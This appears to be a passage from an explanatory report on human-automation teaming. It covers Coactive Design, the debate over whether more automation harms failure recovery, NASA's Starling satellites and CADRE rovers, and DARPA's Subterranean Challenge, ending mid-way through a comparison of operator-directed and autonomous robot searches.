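*Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, offers an alternative that starts from interdependence, the ways people and machines need each other's information, actions or approval. Designers usually divide the tasks first and then build an interface between the person and the machine. In Coactive Design, they work out who will need what from whom, and use this to decide what abilities the machine should have. If a commander might help a drone find its way, the navigation software must be able to accept outside guidance. If the commander needs to know the drone's condition, the drone must be able to report it.

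This requires three properties, and it requires them of both sides:

- Observability: each can see the relevant parts of the other's state. The commander sees the drone's battery level, and the software registers whether the commander has opened its alert.
- Predictability: each can anticipate what the other will do well enough to plan around it. The commander knows that the drone will leave in four minutes, and the drone has an estimate of when the boat will arrive.
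- Directability: each can influence what the other does. The commander can send the drone lower, and the drone can interrupt the commander when its battery is running out.

Designers who use the method fill in an interdependence analysis table. They break a task into steps and rate whether the main performer could do each step reliably alone, unreliably alone, only with help, or not at all. They also note whether another team member could make the step faster or more reliable, or whether the step requires that member's help. The table below is a simplified example for a drone that reports a possible survivor.

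| Step | Drone's ability | Commander's help | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a warm shape on a roof | Alone, but unreliably | Improves reliability | Images of rejected shapes as well as accepted ones |
| Decide whether it is a person | Only with help | Essential | A live view and a command to circle or descend |
| Work out the location | Alone, but unreliably between tall buildings | Improves reliability | A visible margin of error and a marker the commander can move |
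| Keep the shape in view | Alone, until the battery runs low | Improves efficiency by sending a replacement | A countdown to departure |
| Send a boat | Not at all | Essential | The boat's arrival time, sent back to the drone |

The table shows needs that designers would miss if they simply had the drone detect survivors and the commander confirm them. If the drone sends only the shapes it classifies as human, the commander can correct false alarms but can't identify survivors the drone missed. Deciding whether a shape is a person requires both the drone and the commander, so that step fails if the radio link breaks or the commander is busy. The designers could train a second person to confirm sightings, or have the drone save the images and carry them back into radio range.

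Not every possible interaction is worth building, because six drones that each display their battery, confidence, plans and reasons could overwhelm the person they are meant to help. The ratings also reflect the designers' opinions. If the designers wrongly believe that a commander can recognise a person in a blurred image, the table will contain that mistake, and only a test with real operators will reveal it.

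### How people perform when automation fails

If automation weakens the operator in the way Bainbridge describes, more automation should improve normal performance but make failures harder to handle. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea, which a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them had supported. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

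The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a larger share of a function or went beyond analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by results, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A value of +1 means a measure always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

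| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four results point in the predicted direction, although the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The pattern was stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that only supplied information with automation that also helped choose an action. Among these, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured that performance.

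Another flight-simulator experiment suggests that people benefit from keeping the final choice. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the weapon release, after the computer had found and identified the target, than when the computer did everything.

The meta-analysis cannot predict how much worse a fire commander would perform after a failure. It used rankings because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so a small but statistically significant loss counted as much as a large one. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Just one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no difference.

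Jamieson and Skraaning used nuclear control-room simulators to look for a decline in operators' performance under automation. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped it with failures. A search through performance data, videos and interviews flagged 17 cases in which operators had probably lost track of events, compared with 127 in which they had not. After experts examined the 17 cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline was absent. The study varied displays, staffing and scenario difficulty but not the amount of automation, so it did not show how the same operators would have done with less automation.

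Another study, in 2002, automated the written procedures that operators follow. Routine work became more efficient (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014), with no detectable effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. The degrees of freedom are consistent with as few as six participants, if each worked under all three conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe the participants inconsistently, in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

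Their most important evidence is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews used a full-scale simulator to test a plant's pressure-relief system, with either manual procedures or one of three degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues report eight crews in each condition. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. The effect was large, with automation accounting for about 30 per cent of the variation not explained by other measured factors, but it only just reached statistical significance (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05, partial eta-squared = 0.30). Workload and failure performance showed no reliable change.

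Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve stuck while the procedure software kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. Over the flooded town, the equivalent of the stuck valve is a drone losing a motor, which good software could help the commander deal with. An automation failure would be the drone's vision software marking a searched street as empty when someone is still there, which would mislead the commander.

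They also criticize the awareness test because it asked which plant measurements were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They add that eight crews may be too few to detect a real decline, and that the operators reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, an effect statistically stronger than the one for awareness (F(3,63) = 5.12, partial eta-squared = 0.20). The 2019 paper also had no measure of routine performance, although an earlier table by Jamieson and Skraaning listed a result from the same experiment under that heading.

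In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion, and the dispute has since moved to what should count as an automation failure. The objection about the valve is serious enough that their experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. But the meta-analysis does not show that the effect holds for experienced crews in realistic conditions either. Training, teamwork and good displays may protect such crews. In a 2021 presentation for NASA, Wickens himself suggested that transparency, which helps operators see what the automation is doing, can reduce the harm. The meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it had few experiments to compare.

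### Recent evidence on supervisors

Researchers now disagree about the measurements as well as the results. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) defends situation awareness against critics who consider it invalid, partly because scores on awareness tests may not match performance closely. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, describe the field as fading and call on it to embrace AI. Johnson (2025) still treats the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure as clear. A fire service can avoid some of this dispute by measuring results directly, such as how many of the software's mistakes a commander catches and how long each correction takes.

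Much of the evidence on people who supervise automation for long periods comes from driving. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* found that drivers who used automation and turned to other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe later research on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found a poor level of mental workload, and others found about the same level as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

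Low workload alone therefore does not show that supervision works. For example, the light workload in the 2025 battery-dismantling pilot is a good result only if the participants were still checking the steps.

### When a human backup counts

Engineers who want to remove the operator can also cite much of this research, since people who lose attention within half an hour, forget unused skills and cannot check a fast computer may be a poor defence against its mistakes. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, accept that a person can stand by and intervene as a safety function, but only if the developers can argue that the person will do so reliably. They warn against claiming that the operator will prevent every hazard. Patriot missile crews, for example, had authority over their weapons in 2003 and still shot down allied aircraft.

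Suppose the vision software over the flooded town dismisses one survivor in every 100, and the commander, who reviews the rejected images, catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. If the two make their errors independently, together they miss one survivor in 1,000. If long quiet periods reduce the commander's catches to five in ten, they miss one in 200. If rain has blurred the images for both, the commander may catch almost none of the software's mistakes, and the review then adds very little.

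Testing the commander is also difficult. A fire service would need to see a commander catch 29 mistakes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the commander catches at least nine in ten. At one mistake per 100 survivors, this would require about 2,900 survivors, so the service has to stage the mistakes in a simulator. But a commander who meets a mistake every few minutes will be more alert than on a real night, and Bainbridge warns that artificially frequent failures destroy trust in the computer. The staged mistakes should therefore be rare and hidden in long, realistic sessions, which makes the test slow and expensive.

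Software that replaces the operator has to meet the same standard, and its developers have to account for everything the operator did. Alexander and colleagues note that people constantly interpret written procedures and fill gaps in them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an asset, and that training, procedures and automation would rarely succeed without it. For example, a commander who hears from a neighbour that a family has moved from the roof to the attic can redirect the search, even though no procedure covers that case. A test that counted only the commander's errors would miss this contribution.

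The evidence supports different arrangements for different decisions. A drone should avoid wires automatically, because no commander could react in time. The decision to send the only boat may leave a minute for human judgement, and the commander may have information that the drones lack. The fire service should keep that decision with the commander, but not count the commander as a safeguard against the software's mistakes until it has measured how many the commander catches at the end of a long, quiet shift.

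## NASA's Starling satellites and CADRE lunar rovers

Three of the four small satellites in NASA's Starling mission chose some of their own observations without human approval, but the onboard software needed permission from the ground before it could change an orbit. NASA plans to go further with CADRE, a team of three lunar rovers. People will choose an area, and the rovers will divide it up and drive across it without anyone approving each turn. Neither mission puts lives directly at risk, but a bad decision could ruin equipment that nobody can reach to repair, or put a satellite where it could hit someone else's.

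### Four satellites and their operators

Starling launched in July 2023 into an orbit about 575 kilometres up. Each satellite is a 6U CubeSat, about the size of a large shoebox. The primary mission ended in May 2024. *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports full success on three of the mission's five objectives and minimum success on the other two.

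Flight controllers had to improvise early in the mission. Starling-1 leaked propellant and sank into a lower orbit, which left it more than 3,000 kilometres from the others. The controllers had planned to manoeuvre all four satellites into a line, but Starling-1 could not manoeuvre at the time, so they brought the other three towards it and allowed longer for them to drift into place. The satellites reached their formation in mid-November, and weekly manoeuvres then kept them 60 to 100 kilometres apart.

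Blue Canyon Technologies, which supplied the basic spacecraft, commanded the four Starling satellites and scheduled their contacts with ground stations. NASA's Ames Research Center used fewer than two full-time staff for flight dynamics, fewer than four to operate the experiments, and fewer than four for systems engineering and the experiments' software. The total of fewer than ten excludes Blue Canyon's staff, whose numbers Miller and colleagues do not give. The Ames team also checked command sequences on a ground simulator containing real hardware before uploading them.

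These figures do not show how many satellites one person can supervise. Much of the staff's work was preparing and checking experiments, and nobody ran the same mission without the autonomy software for comparison.

### How three satellites agreed on what to observe

The observation software, Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy (DSA), used GPS signals to study the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. Free electrons delay the two GPS frequencies by different amounts, so a receiver that picks up both can estimate how many lie between it and a GPS satellite. Scientists are interested in regions with unusual electron density, such as patches near the poles and bands on either side of the equator.

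The experiment limited how many GPS signals each Starling satellite could select, so the satellites had to share them out. They could explore by spreading themselves over many signals, or concentrate on one promising region and observe it from several positions. The software worked like this:

1. Each satellite estimated electron densities from its own GPS data and gave each available signal a value.
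2. It sent those values and its own state to the other satellites by radio.
3. It used the combined data to calculate the best plan for the whole group.
4. It carried out its own part of that plan.

No satellite was in charge. If all of them had the same data, they would solve the same problem and reach the same plan. A simplified version of the problem is to choose the pairings that maximise this total:

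total value = sum of r(s, g) × x(s, g)

Here r(s, g) is the value of having Starling satellite s follow GPS satellite g, and x(s, g) is 1 if the plan includes that pairing and 0 if it doesn't. No Starling satellite may have more pairings than channels. DSA solved its version with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The method depends on the satellites having the same data. Suppose satellites A and B can each follow one signal, and should not both follow the same one. B has just recalculated the values of its own signals, but A has not received the update. The table shows what each satellite would calculate.

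| Plan | Total on A's old data | Total on B's new data |
|---|---|---|
| A follows signal 1, B follows signal 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| A follows signal 2, B follows signal 1 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

A selects the plan worth 10 and follows signal 2. B selects the plan worth 8 and also follows signal 2. Neither follows signal 1 until the update arrives, even though both programs are working correctly.

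Only three of the four satellites took part in the flight experiment, because Starling-1 never received the necessary software update. A hardware fault limited what the ground could upload to it by radio, and the other satellites could not relay the update because files larger than about 50 kilobytes did not transfer reliably between satellites.

Miller and colleagues define consensus as all the satellites having the same plan. In the sample they published, the three satellites agreed in 893 of 2,709 one-second cycles, or about a third. When they disagreed, they took 2.04 seconds on average, and 46 seconds at most, to agree again. The project's goal was five minutes, and its minimum requirement was 22 minutes.

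If both figures cover the same seconds, the satellites disagreed about 890 times and agreed for only about a second between disagreements. The sample runs from 01:14:57 to 02:50:38, or 5,741 seconds, but the count covers fewer than half of them. Miller and colleagues do not explain the difference, though missing data elsewhere in the record may account for it.

Such short disagreements matter little when the worst result is that two satellites observe the same thing. But agreement does not prove that a plan is good, since three satellites with the same poor estimates would agree on the same poor plan. Engineers on the ground therefore compared the satellites' choices with the best possible allocation. Every satellite sent down its complete GPS data, including data from signals DSA had not selected, so engineers could make this comparison and scientists lost no data when DSA chose badly.

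Operators learned afterwards what the satellites had chosen, and often waited a long time for the full data. The software made and revised the plan without anyone checking each choice, but people had set the purpose of the observations and how to value them, so this was not goal reasoning.

This freedom saved the operators less work than NASA had hoped. Benz reports in *Starling CubeSat Swarm* that software overhead kept DSA from meeting its target for reducing commands from the ground, but he does not say by how much it fell short. He still concludes that traditional operations will not scale to large swarms, and recommends giving swarms goals instead of detailed commands. An experiment with three satellites cannot establish this, though it may be right for a swarm of 100. Benz also lists interaction between people and swarms among the remaining problems.

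### Why ROMEO never moved a satellite in the primary mission

People kept much tighter control over the manoeuvre software, the Reconfiguration and Orbit Maintenance Experiments Onboard (ROMEO), which was meant to keep the satellites in formation. One part estimated each satellite's position, another planned thruster firings, and a third turned the plan into commands.

The satellites could not act on a plan until the ground approved it. Each trial took up to 48 hours:

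1. An hour before the day's first contact with the ground, the software made a plan.
2. The satellite sent the plan down at that contact.
3. Ground staff checked whether the planned manoeuvres would bring it too close to another object in orbit.
4. They made a "go" or "no-go" decision.
5. If the answer was "go", they uploaded the commands that let the software proceed, 24 hours after it had made the plan.

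The plans also had to limit propellant use, which depends on a manoeuvre's delta-v, the change in speed it requires. A plan for routine station-keeping could use no more than 0.6 metres per second of delta-v in total, and no single burn could exceed 0.292 metres per second.

The trials ran into problems before anyone could approve a manoeuvre. In December 2023 and January 2024, the navigation filter, which estimates the orbit from GPS readings, was slow to converge and then did not stay converged. Engineers tuned the filter, adjusted its health checks and changed how it received GPS data.

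On 1 February the software produced its first plan, which needed 4.56 metres per second, more than seven times the limit. Later plans needed a total of about 1.20 metres per second, still twice the limit, and also exceeded the limit on single burns. In March, the software stopped producing plans.

While looking for the cause, engineers found that the filter had the size and shape of the orbit about right but was miscalculating two angles, the orbit's tilt and the direction in which it crosses the equator. This pattern pointed to a mistake in converting positions from a reference frame that rotates with the Earth to one that stays fixed relative to distant objects in space.

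An error in tilt can make a plan very expensive. For small angles, the delta-v needed to change an orbit's tilt is roughly:

delta-v = orbital speed × change in tilt, in radians

The Starling satellites travel at about 7,570 metres per second. If the software wrongly calculated that one satellite's orbit was tilted by a hundredth of a degree relative to the others, correcting the supposed tilt would take about 1.3 metres per second, more than twice the limit. A small calculation error could therefore produce a plan that exceeded the limit, though Miller and colleagues do not say that a tilt error caused the 4.56 plan.

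Engineers could not repair the conversion, so they switched to a different position message from the GPS receiver. The software then produced plans that met every criterion. Before letting it fire the thrusters, the team rehearsed executing the plans with the software's control over the spacecraft disabled, and found that it was sending commands at the wrong times. A burn one minute late would take place about 450 kilometres further along the orbit, putting the satellite on a different path from the one the ground team had checked for collisions.

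ROMEO did not execute any plans during the primary mission. Operators on the ground instead commanded the manoeuvres it was supposed to handle, including a change of formation in March 2024 that added vertical and sideways separation between the satellites.

The propellant limits and the rehearsal stopped different faults. Software could check a plan against the limit of 0.6 metres per second, because this takes no expert judgement. But approving a plan protects a mission only if the machine then carries it out as specified. The plans that met every criterion would have passed the propellant check, and perhaps the go/no-go review too, because the remaining fault was in how the software executed them.

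### The extended mission

NASA kept the satellites in service under the name Starling 1.5+ and changed their tasks through software. In 2025 the operators let an updated version of DSA control some of the hardware. NASA reports that when a satellite detected a spike in the ionosphere's density, it switched on its radio and sent the others an alert, and the group made a shared observation plan. The satellites also exchanged large files by breaking them into pieces, which addressed the weakness that had helped keep Starling-1 out of the original experiment.

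This expanded DSA's authority modestly. Switching on a radio unnecessarily wastes power but does not move the satellite. People also wrote the commands that the software combined into its responses.

The extension used a newer program for orbit control, autoNGC, which can navigate and work out manoeuvres on board. Another Starling experiment tracked nearby objects with the cameras that satellites use to orient themselves by the stars. NASA says the two together can plan manoeuvres to avoid such objects. Its description of these tests does not mention ROMEO or report that a satellite carried out a burn it had planned itself. Benz's slides on new experiments still list timing problems as the reason autonomous manoeuvres had not taken place, and identify general-purpose software for formation control as the biggest need.

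Miller and colleagues also planned a test with SpaceX's Starlink satellites in which spacecraft and their ground systems would negotiate, through a hub on the ground, which of two satellites should move to avoid a collision. Operators now often arrange this with each other manually, which is becoming impractical as low orbits fill up. The system would automate part of this coordination as well as the planning, so a timing fault like ROMEO's could mislead another satellite's operator.

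### CADRE's elected leader

CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) has not flown, so any evidence about how the rovers perform comes from tests on Earth. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) gave an expected launch date of 2025 or 2026, and *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) gave late 2026. The rovers will travel on IM-3, a commercial lander mission that NASA's *Moon Base* launch schedule lists for early 2027. *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (Jspace News, 2026) repeated that target on 16 November 2026. Intuitive Machines, which builds the lander, is timing the mission to fit the completion of its own satellite for lunar orbit, according to *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (Jspace News, 2026).

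The team will consist of three rovers and a base station that relays messages to Earth and helps with calculations. In Reiner Gamma, a region on the Moon's near side, the rovers will first map an area with stereo cameras, then drive in formation while scanning beneath the surface with radar. Kanjumba expects the mission to last about two weeks.

One member of the team, the leader, plans for everyone. The leader can be a rover or the base station. Every ten seconds, an algorithm selects a member to appoint the leader, and that member chooses whichever one is furthest from its temperature and power limits. The system changes leader only when conditions have changed substantially, so that leadership does not switch back and forth over small differences. Another member, the "designated survivor", keeps a copy of the leader's information. If the leader fails, the team should be without a planner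 for at most ten seconds.

The rovers send the leader their maps, positions and other planning data. The leader then schedules tasks in order of priority, placing each as close as possible to its preferred time. It leaves out any task that would break a limit, for example by draining a rover's battery below about 20 per cent or heating its processor above 65°C. Around lunar noon, the temperature limit allows only a few minutes of driving. The leader reviews the schedule once a second and hands over each task about five seconds before it should start.

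The rover that receives a task checks it again using its own sensors, so it can catch a bad plan based on out-of-date information. For example, the leader might assign rover 2 a drive based on a temperature reading that is several seconds old. If rover 2's sensors show that its processor is now too hot, its control software can delay the drive or declare the task a failure. The leader then makes a new plan.

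A change of leader also creates a risk that two leaders will give conflicting orders. The old leader therefore stops issuing tasks as soon as it learns of the change. Each rover drops any tasks it has not started, finishes or cleans up the ones in progress, and reports that it is ready. The new leader waits for every rover's report before it starts planning. The procedure takes some time, but it prevents a rover from working for two leaders at once.

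### What CADRE's operators keep

People on Earth will not steer the rovers, but they will decide what the team is for and where it may work. They will set:

- The region: the boundary of the area to explore.
- The waypoint: the place the team must reach during a radar drive, typically tens of metres away.
- The formation: the distances between the rovers, and how far they may deviate from them.
- The participants: which rovers take part. Operators can exclude one that has failed or that they want to investigate.

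The rovers will do the rest. On a mapping run, the leader divides the unexplored ground into one section per rover and redraws the sections as the map fills in. On a radar drive, it calculates a path for the whole team and gives each rover a corridor to stay in, with a time for each part of the corridor. If one rover cannot keep to its corridor, the others must stop while the leader calculates a new path.

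Rabideau and colleagues argue that the usual method, in which people write timed instructions for each spacecraft, does not extend well to a team whose members have different batteries and temperatures and may drop out without warning. Even a single rover can lose a lot of time waiting for instructions. They cite research in which NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars was idle for up to 28 per cent of the time when it relied on plans from the ground. But a radio signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so the argument for CADRE's autonomy rests more on the difficulty of coordinating several machines than on distance.

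### The timer and the late abort message

A timer shuts down the whole CADRE team at 25 and 55 minutes past each hour, so the team has to work in sessions of at most 25 minutes. A separate configurable chip, called a field-programmable gate array, controls the timer, and the planning software cannot change the shutdown times. Before each shutdown, the planner must stop any driving and save the data.

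If the planner fails to stop the rovers, the chip switches them off. This is a stronger safeguard than relying on the planner to track time, because a fault in the planner cannot disable it. The rule is also simple to test because it does not depend on a camera, a map or an estimate of position.

However, the timer limits only how long the rovers can run. A rover can still drive into a crater within 25 minutes, or restart with the same faulty software. To keep a rover from driving into a crater, engineers would need an independent way to detect craters, which would be harder to build and test than a timer.

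Rabideau and colleagues also admit a weakness in how the rovers stop each other. If rover 2 meets a rock during a formation drive and cannot stay in its corridor, it reports this to the leader, which sends an "abort" message to rovers 1 and 3. If either message arrives late, the others keep driving as though the formation were intact. The team has tried to reduce the delay by shrinking the abort message to a single task number, but cannot guarantee that it will arrive in time.

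They suspect that no design could remove this problem completely while messages can be late. They relate it to the coordinated attack problem, a classic computer science problem in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only through messengers who may be captured. The first general needs confirmation that the message arrived, the second needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on, so no number of messages can make both certain. Rovers whose messages may not arrive face the same uncertainty about whether everyone has stopped.

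An operator on Earth could not close this gap, because the warning would have to travel to Earth and back. For CADRE, a late message would probably make a set of radar measurements useless. Drones crossing the same narrow street in the flooded town could collide, so they would need to stay far enough apart to be safe even when a message is late.

### What the rover tests covered

The engineers tested the planning system in several stages. In simulation, they made tasks start late, finish early or late, or fail, and checked that the planner and the rovers responded correctly. These tests exposed several mistakes in how the team had defined the tasks. They then ran the full flight software on the same type of computer that the rovers use.

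In outdoor tests in California, development rovers explored areas from 6 by 6 metres to 22 by 13 metres, including at night with harsh shadows. They also drove in formation to goals 6 to 20 metres away. When one rover could not stay in its corridor, the others stopped as intended.

Engineers had to keep the Moon-bound rovers in a cleanroom, so they could not be driven outdoors. The rovers stayed still there while the hardware timer ran them through more than nine hours of continuous sleep and wake cycles. The planner handled sudden drops in battery charge and spikes in temperature.

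Each set of tests left out part of the real mission. The development rovers drove over rocks and craters, but they had no sensors for temperature or battery charge, and their team had three members instead of four. The flight team had these sensors and all four members, but its rovers stood still during the long cleanroom runs. Rabideau and colleagues describe which behaviours they verified but give no failure rate, so the tests do not establish how often the team would fail on the Moon.

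### Shared data or an elected leader

DSA and CADRE both produce a plan for the whole group without a person drawing it up, but they handle disagreement differently.

| | Shared data (DSA) | Elected leader (CADRE) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the plan | Every satellite, for the whole group | The leader, for the whole group |
| What it needs | The same data on every satellite | Data from every rover on the leader |
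| Effect of old data | Satellites may follow conflicting plans | The rovers may receive a bad plan, which they can refuse |
| Loss of one member | The others can go on planning | Up to ten seconds without a planner, if it was the leader |

Rabideau and colleagues considered shared data reasonable for Starling because radio links between satellites in low orbit are fairly predictable. On the Moon, rocks and disturbed soil may block or weaken signals unpredictably. Rovers with different data could then work against each other, and engineers would struggle to find out why.

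Starling's figures partly support this concern. Its network was more than 90 per cent reliable, yet the satellites had different plans for about two thirds of the published sample. Plans diverged not only when messages were lost, but also when the value of an observation changed or a GPS satellite moved out of view. But two seconds of disagreement is more serious for a team that must move in step than for one that is choosing radio signals.

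An elected leader also makes the operator's job easier because there is only one current plan to inspect. The team still needs to communicate, as the late abort message shows. Nobody has run both methods on the same team doing the same job, so engineers must choose between them mainly by judging how good the radio links will be.

### Free observations and approved manoeuvres

NASA's different treatment of DSA and ROMEO makes sense given how much harm a mistake could do and how long the decision could wait. DSA's choices could do little harm because the satellites kept all the GPS data. Asking for approval would also have defeated the purpose, since the values of the observations could change from one second to the next and contact with the ground was intermittent.

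A burn uses propellant that the satellite cannot replace and may put it on a collision course. Miller and colleagues explain that the ground checks were meant to keep autonomous manoeuvres from endangering other objects in orbit. In NASA's 2005 DART mission, a spacecraft tried to approach another satellite without help from the ground and hit it after a series of faults (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*). Starling's operators normally adjusted the formation once a week, so waiting a day for approval made little difference.

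Some burns should not require human approval, though. In 2005, software steered the impactor of NASA's Deep Impact mission into a comet. The collision was intended, and the impactor was too far away for anyone on Earth to approve each correction in time. In 2007, the Orbital Express experiment showed that autonomous approach and docking could work in Earth orbit.

Hobbs and colleagues developed an intermediate arrangement for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. A neural network proposes how a satellite should move, and a separate checker passes the command on or changes it to keep the satellite within safety limits. The checker can enforce 14 limits at once, on things such as movement, power and temperature. The operator selects the network and sets the limits beforehand, monitors both programs, and can override them with commands from the ground.

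The laboratory has so far tested this system in simulation and on small drones that stand in for satellites, and has left studies with operators for later. When the researchers trained a network with the safety checker on but did not penalise the network for needing correction, it came to depend on the checker in risky situations instead of learning to avoid them. This is a risk with safety checkers in general, because such a network could be dangerous if the checker failed, even if the network's record until then looked perfect.

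Driving a CADRE rover is riskier than choosing a GPS signal but less risky than firing a thruster. A wrong turn could strand a rover, but having operators approve every turn would use up much of a two-week mission. NASA therefore controls the area, the formation and the running time, and lets the rovers choose their own turns.

The decision to send a rescue boat in the flooded town is harder than any of these decisions. Like a burn, it may be impossible to undo in time, but the commander has perhaps a minute to approve it, while Starling's operators had a day. The drones would have to present the few facts that matter quickly enough for the commander to judge them, and none of the Starling or CADRE tests examined whether a person can make that judgment in so little time.

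## Underground search with and without an operator

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Subterranean Challenge, in which one person had an hour to search an unknown underground site with a team of robots. The competition ended in September 2021 with a final in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. Researchers from one of the two top-scoring teams later ran similar missions both with an operator directing the robots and without one. The human-factors argument about full autonomy had lacked this kind of comparison.

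### How the competition worked

DARPA's *SubT* describes the main scenario as giving a small team a picture of an underground space before they enter it, for instance after a mine collapse or an earthquake. The competition's final combined tunnels, caves and an urban section with a subway platform. In the prize round, eight teams each had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including backpacks, mobile phones, rooms filled with carbon dioxide and mannequins representing survivors.

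A report scored one point if it named the right type of object and gave its location to within five metres. Each team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. DARPA barred team members from entering the course, and only one person per team, the human supervisor, could communicate with the robots inside. This rule pushed teams towards autonomy because, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory explains, one operator would struggle to control even two or three robots at once in such a place.

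Communications often failed underground. Robots dropped radio relays along the way, but a robot that went beyond the last relay had to continue alone. Its discoveries counted only if it came back into range or passed its data to another robot that did.

Team CERBERUS and Team CSIRO Data61 each scored 23 points, and Team MARBLE came third with 18, according to Robohub's *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*. CERBERUS won the tie-break because it reported its last object slightly earlier.

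### What the supervisors did

A supervisor's job depended on how much the robots could do alone. At a preliminary event in 2020, Team Coordinated Robotics drove its robots by video, one at a time. Each robot went in until the video link began to fail, backed up into range and served as a relay for the next. Team CoSTAR, which included JPL, gave its supervisor a software assistant called Copilot. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that Copilot and an interface modelled on video games left the supervisor more time for the search itself.

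*Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels of robot autonomy that CSIRO, an Australian research organisation, tried in three years. At first, the supervisor placed waypoints by hand. In 2020 the robots explored autonomously, with no option for human input. For the final, the team used "directed autonomy", in which the robots choose their own tasks but the supervisor can change their priorities.

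The robots divided the work by bidding for tasks, most of which meant exploring an edge of the known map. A task lost value the longer a robot would need to complete it:

value of a task = reward × λ^t

A task's value is its reward multiplied by λ^t, where t is the expected completion time and λ is a number below 1. Every exploration task had the same reward, because robots that assigned higher rewards to large open spaces had ignored narrow tunnels and doorways. With equal rewards, the robots favoured whichever task was closest. Suppose the reward is 10 and λ is 0.9, with t in minutes. A side passage one minute away has a value of 9, while an unexplored tunnel five minutes away has a value of 5.9. If a supervisor who expects more from the tunnel doubles its reward, its value rises to 11.8 and the robot goes there instead.

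CSIRO entered the prize round with two four-legged Spot robots and two tracked robots that each carried a drone. In both practice rounds, a Spot had lost contact and then fallen on the train tracks in the urban section. This time the supervisor lowered the priority of the area leading to the tracks before the Spot went out of range. The instruction was still useful while the Spot was out of contact, when it climbed to the subway platform, explored it and took the stairs down. The Spot later brought back some of the data from the other Spot, which had fallen in the cave.

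By the last minutes, three of the four ground robots could not move. The supervisor drove the fourth into the cave, partly by joystick, until it connected with a fallen Spot, and the team scored its 23rd point with 25 seconds left. One more point would have won the competition, but three other detections (two phones and a gas reading) went unreported. Kottege and colleagues say these were hard to locate given the supervisor's workload at that stage. An analysis by the organisers, cited in the same paper, called supervisors both an enabler of the mission and its weak link.

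Supervisors also had to check what the robots reported. CSIRO's robots sent 203 reports during the hour, and only 29 were genuine. If the supervisor had submitted 45 of them at random, about six would have been genuine. Gas and phone signals needed more interpretation because they showed only that a source was somewhere near the robot. At the 2020 event, a GeekWire reporter watched CSIRO's operator turn a robot's gas reading into coordinates that scored a point.

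### Sixteen missions, six comparisons

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports on 16 missions with CSIRO's robots, totalling ten hours. Only 12 compare searches with and without an operator. The other four were 60-minute runs in natural caves in Queensland, all with an operator. The teams found 16 of 44 objects, two of which the operator identified by inspecting the map. Operators used direct control only 3.6 per cent of the time, which led the researchers to ask whether the robots needed direction at all.

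The 12 controlled missions lasted 30 minutes each and took place over three days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. The researchers built three courses from tunnels, ramps, rocks, barriers and dead ends, and hid 16 objects in each. Two operators each completed two missions per course, first directing the robots and then leaving them to work autonomously. Most missions used two tracked robots and one Spot, and one pair of missions used a second Spot. Both operators had about 100 hours of experience with the system.

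In the supervised missions, the operator could drive a robot, set its waypoints or change its task and search area. In the autonomous missions, the operator started the robots but could not direct them afterwards, even if one got stuck. The operator still confirmed each detection before it scored, and a safety observer followed each robot, ready to stop it. "Full robot autonomy" in this study therefore means only that nobody directed the search.

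### What the operator's direction added

The supervised teams found more objects overall, but three of the six pairs tied. The table's object counts for each mission come from the study's records.

| Missions | With direction | Without direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
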